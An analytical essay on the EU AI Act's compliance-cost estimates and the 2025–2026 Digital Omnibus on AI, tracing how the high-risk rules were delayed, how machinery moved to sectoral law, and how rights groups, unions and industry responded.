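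Draghi's other main figure concerns the GDPR rather than the AI Act. He said that the GDPR had raised the cost of data by about 20% for EU firms compared with American ones. The likely source is a 2024 study by Demirer, Jiménez Hernández, Li and Peng, which his earlier report cites for cost increases of up to 24% in software and an average of 18% in sectors such as manufacturing. Data is only one of a company's costs, so the figure does not mean that products became 20% more expensive. It supports his complaint about data protection law, which AI developers have to follow alongside the AI Act.

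Estimates of the AI Act's cost vary widely. The Commission estimated at most €500 million. In 2021, Mueller gave a much higher estimate in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank. According to Tech Monitor, a Commission official called the costs "largely overstated" and said the think tank had overestimated how many systems would be high-risk.

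Mueller also put the cost for a small or medium-sized company with a high-risk system at up to €400,000. That number was based on research by CEPS, a Brussels think tank, which objected to this use of it (CEPS, 2021). CEPS had estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain, so €400,000 is roughly the top of the range plus a year's maintenance. A company would pay all of this only if it had no such system already, and further products would cost it less. Many manufacturers of regulated products already have a quality management system, so the full cost is more likely to fall on a young software company.

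Industry has continued to publish high cost estimates. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion article, gives initial costs of €320,000 to €600,000 for a company of 50 people whose AI tool falls under Annex I, and up to €150,000 a year after that. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE estimates the cost to all companies at about €3.3 billion a year, according to Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry*.

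The burden looks small for general-purpose models. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) calculated that complying with even the strictest version under negotiation would cost 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model. This is compatible with industry's results, since an amount that hardly matters to the developer of a large model can be a serious expense for a company of 50 people. Together, the results support Draghi's point that regulation weighs more on small firms, but not his use of the rules for the largest models as an example.

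All these figures are forecasts, and several concern drafts of the Act. Draghi noted in 2024 that the public sector has no single method for measuring regulatory burden, that consultants and trade associations often produce the estimates, and that these estimates hardly consider the benefits of regulation. Bruegel's *Efficiency and distribution in the European Union's digital deregulation push* (2025) criticised the Commission for planning to cut digital rules without rigorously analysing the effects. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* questions whether looser rules would mainly benefit European companies while foreign technology firms dominate the market. Draghi had expected simpler rules to help smaller European firms in particular. Relief aimed at small companies would do that, but a general loosening would also help their larger competitors.

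Meyers considers the Act more proportionate than its critics claim. Most AI applications face few obligations. Providers of high-risk systems must reduce risks only as far as reasonably possible and may choose how to comply. He cites research suggesting that other factors contribute much more than regulation to Europe's weak growth.

But Meyers agrees with industry that the Act is hard to predict. The Commission can add new uses to the high-risk list, so an investor may fund a product that later becomes subject to expensive requirements. Member states have also chosen different kinds of authorities to enforce the Act, and a data protection authority may read the same provision differently from a product safety authority. If enforcers disagree, companies will not get the uniform rules that a horizontal law was supposed to provide. Meyers also expects the Act's substantive requirements to cost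 companies more than its reporting duties, so cutting paperwork would bring only limited relief.

Manufacturers whose products already have their own safety law must also reconcile its terms and requirements with those of the AI Act, even where one assessor checks the product against both. EAIF complained that some of the Act's vague terms conflict with other EU digital laws. The policy brief *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) proposed a more sector-specific approach to sort out overlapping rules while keeping the Act's protection of fundamental rights.

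A two-year pause would not have solved this problem, because a machine builder would have faced the same two laws afterward. According to Techzine's *CEOs of Siemens and SAP*, Roland Busch, the chief executive of Siemens, refused to sign the July letter because it did not go far enough. He and the head of the software company SAP wanted the EU to revise the rules themselves.

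## November 2025 to December 2026: the Digital Omnibus, from proposal to law

The Commission proposed a pause on 19 November 2025, four months after ruling one out. The proposal, the Digital Omnibus on AI, COM(2025) 836, was a bill to amend the AI Act and, in minor ways, the EU's civil aviation law. A separate proposal on data and data protection law came with it and was still under negotiation when last reported.

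### A start date tied to the standards

*Euroopa Komisjoni digiõiguse lihtsustamise Omnibus pakett* (Riigikantselei, 2025), a file from the Estonian Government Office, contains the text of the proposal. The Commission argued, much as the July letters had, that late standards would make compliance far more expensive, and added that member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

The Commission therefore proposed a conditional start for the high-risk rules. It would first have to decide that companies had enough support, which could include harmonised standards, common specifications and its own guidelines. The rules would apply to Annex III systems six months after that decision and to Annex I products twelve months after it. Without a decision, they would apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

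For example, a decision on 1 January 2027 would have started the rules for hiring software on 1 July 2027 and those for lifts on 1 January 2028. A decision after 2 June 2027 would not have changed when the rules for hiring software started, because the latest permitted start date would have come first.

The Commission put the possible savings at €297.2 million to €433.2 million. The European Parliament's research service gave a slightly lower maximum of €429.5 million a year, more than half of which (€222.75 million) would come from ending companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI. The new timetable would save €68 million to €204 million, and relief for medium-sized companies would save €2.5 million. Parliament and Council later kept a weaker duty on staff training, so companies will probably not save the full €222.75 million, and the delay will save money only until the rules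 begin to apply.

The Commission proposed the amendments without an impact assessment, calling them technical and saying there were no policy options it could meaningfully compare. But the research service pointed out that the Commission's own guidance requires an assessment whenever it has a choice between options. The negotiations soon produced two alternatives, fixed dates and a sectoral approach to machinery.

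### Agreement on dates, dispute over products

The Council adopted its position on 13 March 2026, and Parliament followed on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, according to Conventus Law. Both turned the Commission's latest possible dates into fixed ones.

Under the conditional start, companies would not have known the date until the Commission decided, and might then have had only six months to prepare. The European Parliament said the postponement was meant to prevent legal uncertainty, which a fixed date does better. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, wanted fixed dates, while SME United, which represents small firms, wanted to keep the link to standards. Two telecommunications associations asked for a full year after the standards were in place.

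The final law addresses the small firms' concern only in a recital, which says the Commission should have the necessary support in place in time.

It was harder to agree on how to regulate AI in products that already had their own safety rules. On 12 March, several business organisations had asked the EU to do so through sectoral law. Parliament's committees wanted to lighten the burden on these products, while the Council had asked only for guidance from the Commission. Germany, which has a large machine-building industry, demanded an exemption for machinery.

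Negotiators met on 28 April for the second and last scheduled session. They had already agreed on the dates, but the talks broke down over AI in products covered by their own safety laws, according to IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center*. Conventus Law says the disagreement was over conformity assessment, or how the checks under the AI Act would fit with those under product law.

The failure put the delay at risk. Without a new law, the rules for Annex III systems would have applied from 2 August 2026, as IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* noted. The Next Web (2026) warned that many companies had counted on the delay and were not ready.

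Parliament and Council reached a deal on 7 May. Machinery moved to its own sectoral law, while the other products in Section A of Annex I stayed under the AI Act, with a new procedure for removing overlaps. Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council gave final approval on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Official Journal published the law on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and it entered into force three days later, six days before the 2 August deadline.

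The high-risk rules now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and to Annex I products from 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months.

### Machinery returns to sectoral law

The Commission had planned only to issue guidelines on how the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, the EU's 2023 safety law for machines, fit together. The final law instead deletes machinery from Section A and adds the Machinery Regulation to Section B, beside the laws on cars and aircraft. That leaves eleven laws in Section A and nine in Section B.

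For machinery, the AI Act now does little more than determine which AI systems are high-risk. The Commission must write the requirements into the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, detailed rules it adopts under powers granted by Parliament and Council. Either institution can block such an act within two months, or four if one of them asks for more time.

The Commission's delegated acts must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy, quality management and the reporting of serious incidents. They must provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can follow those written for the AI Act and benefit from the presumption of conformity.

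The requirements should therefore stay close to the AI Act's, but manufacturers will find them in machinery law and deal with its authorities and procedures. The duties of deployers may be lost for machines, because the list of provisions that the Commission must carry over omits Article 26, which contains them. Under that article, an employer must assign competent people to oversee a high-risk system and inform workers before using one at the workplace. General workplace safety law still binds the employer.

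Medical devices, toys, lifts and the other products in Section A remain directly under the AI Act. The Commission can exempt them from individual requirements where the product's own law provides equivalent or better protection, provided the overall level of protection does not fall. For instance, if medical device law already required equivalent risk management, the Commission could exempt those devices from the AI Act's risk management requirements but keep the Act's rules on data. It must adopt the delegated acts for these exemptions by 2 August 2027, a year before the requirements begin to apply, and publish guidelines on avoiding duplicate work by 1 August 2027.

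The amendment also narrows the term "safety component", which determines whether AI in a product is high-risk. The term no longer covers systems that serve only convenience, efficiency or quality control and have no bearing on safety, but it always covers systems whose failure would endanger people's health or safety.

The law explains poorly why machinery needed different treatment from lifts. One recital says that the AI Act complements the product laws in Annex I "without duplicating them". Another says that the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation might overlap, and justifies the move by the "specific nature" of machinery without saying what that is. Germany's demand explains the distinction better than the recitals do. Makers of other products can now ask for the same treatment.

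### A hiring tool and an industrial robot

Suppose a factory buys software that ranks job applicants, and it buys a robot whose AI system stops the arm when a person comes too close. Suppose also that machinery law requires a third party to assess the robot, which makes its AI system high-risk.

| | Hiring tool | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Route into the high-risk class | Annex III, employment | Annex I, machinery |
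| Source of the AI requirements under the 2024 text | AI Act | AI Act, alongside machinery law |
| Start under the 2024 text | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Source of the AI requirements since July 2026 | AI Act | Machinery Regulation, once the Commission has amended it |
| Start since July 2026 | 2 December 2027 | By 2 August 2028 |

The developer of the hiring tool has to meet the same requirements as before, but the 16-month delay can have a much longer effect. The high-risk rules do not apply to systems already on the market when the rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. If the developer sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling that version without ever meeting the requirements. Under the original timetable, this exception would have covered only tools first sold before August 2026. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by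 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

The robot's manufacturer gains more because it can work from the Machinery Regulation alone instead of reconciling two laws, although it will not know the exact AI requirements until the Commission has written them. If the robot's AI only improved energy use and could not endanger anyone by failing, it would not be high-risk.

Under the AI Act, the factory will have duties as a deployer of the hiring tool but none for the robot. If its building has a lift with an AI safety component, the Act's requirements will apply directly to the lift's manufacturer. Similar software for detecting people could therefore fall under different laws in the lift and in the robot.

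### Other changes

The new ban on "nudifier" apps and other systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material has applied since 2 December 2026. Providers that consider a system in an Annex III area exempt from the high-risk class must still register it, but they have to submit less information than before. Companies must support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure that it reaches a sufficient level. Simplified documentation and lower maximum fines, previously reserved for small and medium-sized companies, now extend to somewhat larger ones. Besides its role on very large online platforms, the AI Office becomes the sole supervisor of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model.

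### Too much, too little or only a delay

Rights groups and consumer organisations had criticised the proposal from the start, and the research service's briefing records the main objections. The European consumer organisation BEUC said the changes went far beyond targeted modification, and objected to the delay, the end of registration for exempt systems and the weaker rules on AI literacy. Joshua Franco of Amnesty International's technology programme warned that people would have even less protection against harmful AI. The EU's data protection authorities supported the aim of easing implementation but opposed the changes to the registration and AI literacy rules.

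Parliament and Council accepted some of this criticism. They kept the registration requirement, left companies with a duty on AI literacy, and allowed the use of sensitive data to detect bias only where strictly necessary. They also kept the delay, which Daniel Schnurr of the Centre on Regulation in Europe considered reasonable. It is easier to defend than the other cuts because the standards were missing. But a rejected job applicant will have to rely on discrimination and data protection law until December 2027, and for longer if the employer uses an older tool.

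Trade unionists objected most to the machinery exemption. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, describe a forklift whose AI emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague, with no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They complain that the exemption leaves safeguards for workers unresolved for two years, and that standards cannot replace protections missing from the law.

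The high-risk rules for Annex I products would have started in August 2028 anyway, so the two years are not a result of the exemption. The danger is that the Commission misses its deadline for the delegated acts. If machinery had stayed in Section A, the AI Act's requirements would have applied in August 2028 without further action. Now they depend on the delegated acts, and the law provides no substitute if these come late. This is a serious weakness, given how late the standards were.

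Ståhl and Romani also fear that narrowing the definition of "safety component" further could exclude AI-supported braking. The current definition should cover their forklift, because its brake is meant to prevent injuries and a brake failure endangers people.

Vera Lúcia Raposo, who had argued that the AI Act overregulates and sets overly demanding requirements for high-risk systems, criticised the Omnibus from the opposite direction. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and concludes that they only gave the EU more time. Her post misdates the Draghi report to 2021 and counts 17 months of delay for Annex III systems instead of 16, but neither error affects her argument.

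She is largely right about Annex III. The developer of a hiring tool faces nearly the same requirements as before, only later, so anyone who thought them excessive in 2024 has little reason to change their mind. She is less right about machinery, because the EU changed which law regulates it. She also overlooks the systems that reach the market during the delay and may never have to comply.

Industry had also hoped for more. *Omnibus agreement*, a commentary on the May deal by the law firm Linklaters, welcomes the delay and the machinery change but says that the original proposal made only modest simplifications and that the negotiations weakened them. In July, Stan (2026) reported in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry found the EU's wider deregulation drive too slow, while digital rights groups thought it went too far.

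The business organisations that wrote in March wanted sectoral rules for every product with its own safety law and got them only for machinery. The new procedure could resolve much of their complaint about overlapping laws without removing more products from the AI Act, depending on how many requirements the Commission is willing to lift by August 2027.

Changes to sectoral product laws could still exempt more products from the AI Act's requirements. In its response to the omnibus, the Standing Committee of European Doctors warned that a revision of the Medical Devices Regulation might stop the Act's high-risk safeguards from applying to medical AI. This would affect patients more directly than the machinery exemption. In November 2026, civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement of the Act (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).
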